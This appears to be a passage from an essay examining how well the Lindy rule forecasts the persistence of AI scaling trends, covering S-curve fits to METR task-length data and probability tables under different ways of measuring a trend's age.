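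The 22% figure depends on the version of the rule. Alexander says the trend will last "on average" another seven years, but under the formula x/(a + x), seven years is the median. The average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. Ord gives a general version in which the chance of ending is 1 − (a/(a + x))^α. Alexander's calculation sets α to 1, which gives 22%. For the average remaining life to equal the trend's age, α must be 2, which raises the chance to 40%. In another version, a trend's health drifts up and down at random until it hits zero, which makes α 1/2 and lowers the chance to 12%.

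Alexander's main example of a premature sigmoid comes from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates of the length of software tasks that 15 leading models could complete. The fit put the inflection point, after which growth slows, at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. This type of curve is at half its final height at the inflection point, so the fit implied that task lengths would never reach twice their fitted level on that date. According to Alexander, the next model released was already above the curve.

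The example is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who called continued exponential growth plausible and said they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show that the existing data could support either view. Their S-curve had a much smaller error than METR's exponential, but the two errors aren't comparable. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the task lengths, while Ge and colleagues used the raw lengths, which gives the latest models almost all the weight.

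They also tried a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Its inflection points were in November 2024 and June 2026. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR's published series ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so it can't show whether reasoning began to level off in June.

An inflection point is hard to predict because the early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential. At 1% of its final height, the curve is only 1% below its initial exponential, and at 10% it is 10% below. If a quantity starts out doubling every seven months, it goes from 10% of its final height to the inflection point in 22 months. METR's estimates of task length are far less precise than 10%, so a forecaster would get less than two years' warning.

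Alexander's other examples are the solar forecasts and the United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off. He picked all three because forecasters had predicted a slowdown too early. Someone could use von Foerster's population curve, clock speeds and accelerator energies to make an equally persuasive list of trends that people wrongly expected to continue.

### How old is AI scaling?

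Alexander applies the Lindy rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, so seven years may be too long. The Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in 2024, which made its current slope about two years old in May 2026. The rule then gives an even chance that the slope will change again within the next two years, possibly by getting steeper.

People also don't examine trends at random moments, although Gott's argument assumes they do. Von Foerster's paper appeared when population growth was a major public worry, and the growth rate peaked about ten years later. AI scaling attracts attention now partly because training runs have become so expensive, and that expense is also a reason to expect their growth to slow.

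The answer can also depend on whether a trend's age is measured in years or in doublings. The world had about 0.25 billion people two thousand years before von Foerster's paper, so the population had doubled about 3.6 times by 1960. It fell behind the formula 33 years later, after another 0.9 doublings. The Lindy rule gives a 2,000-year-old trend a 1.6% chance of ending that soon, but the chance is 20% if age is counted in doublings.

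Measuring the length of a steady exponential trend in years or in orders of magnitude gives the same answer, because each year adds the same number of orders of magnitude. The answers differ when the pace changes. The table shows the chance that the growth of AI training compute ends before reaching each of two milestones, assuming that tenfold growth takes 1.6 years and growth by seven orders of magnitude takes 11 years. GPT-2 used roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP in 2019, and GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10^26.

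| How age is counted | Age | Ends before another tenfold increase | Ends before seven more orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 2019 | 7 | 18% | 61% |
| Years since 2010 | 16 | 9% | 41% |
| Orders of magnitude since GPT-2 | 5.4 | 16% | 56% |
| FLOP in the largest run | 9.4 × 10^26 | 90% | over 99.9% |

The starting date matters more here than whether we count in years or orders of magnitude. But if compute only doubled each year from now on, the next tenfold increase would take 3.3 years. The chance of the trend ending before that increase would then rise from 18% to 32% counting years from 2019, but stay at 16% counting orders of magnitude.

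Unlike the other rows, counting plain FLOP reflects the fact that chips, electricity and money run out in absolute amounts. The next tenfold increase needs far more of each than all the earlier ones combined, but counting orders of magnitude treats a step that once cost thousands of dollars as no easier than one that costs billions. Counting plain FLOP still seems absurd, because by that measure almost every past tenfold increase should have failed. A forecaster who can estimate the cost of the next increase should use that estimate instead of the Lindy rule. Ord's analysis also implies this, since he notes that Gott's version depends on knowing nothing except a trend's age.

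The age of the law that relates loss to compute is better measured by the range of compute over which researchers have checked it than by years. If nobody trained a larger model for ten years, the law would be ten years older but no better tested. Kaplan's group checked it over eight orders of magnitude, which gives an 11% chance that it fails within the next order of magnitude and a 47% chance that it fails within the next seven. OpenAI's successful forecast for GPT-4 extended the tested range and would lower both figures somewhat.
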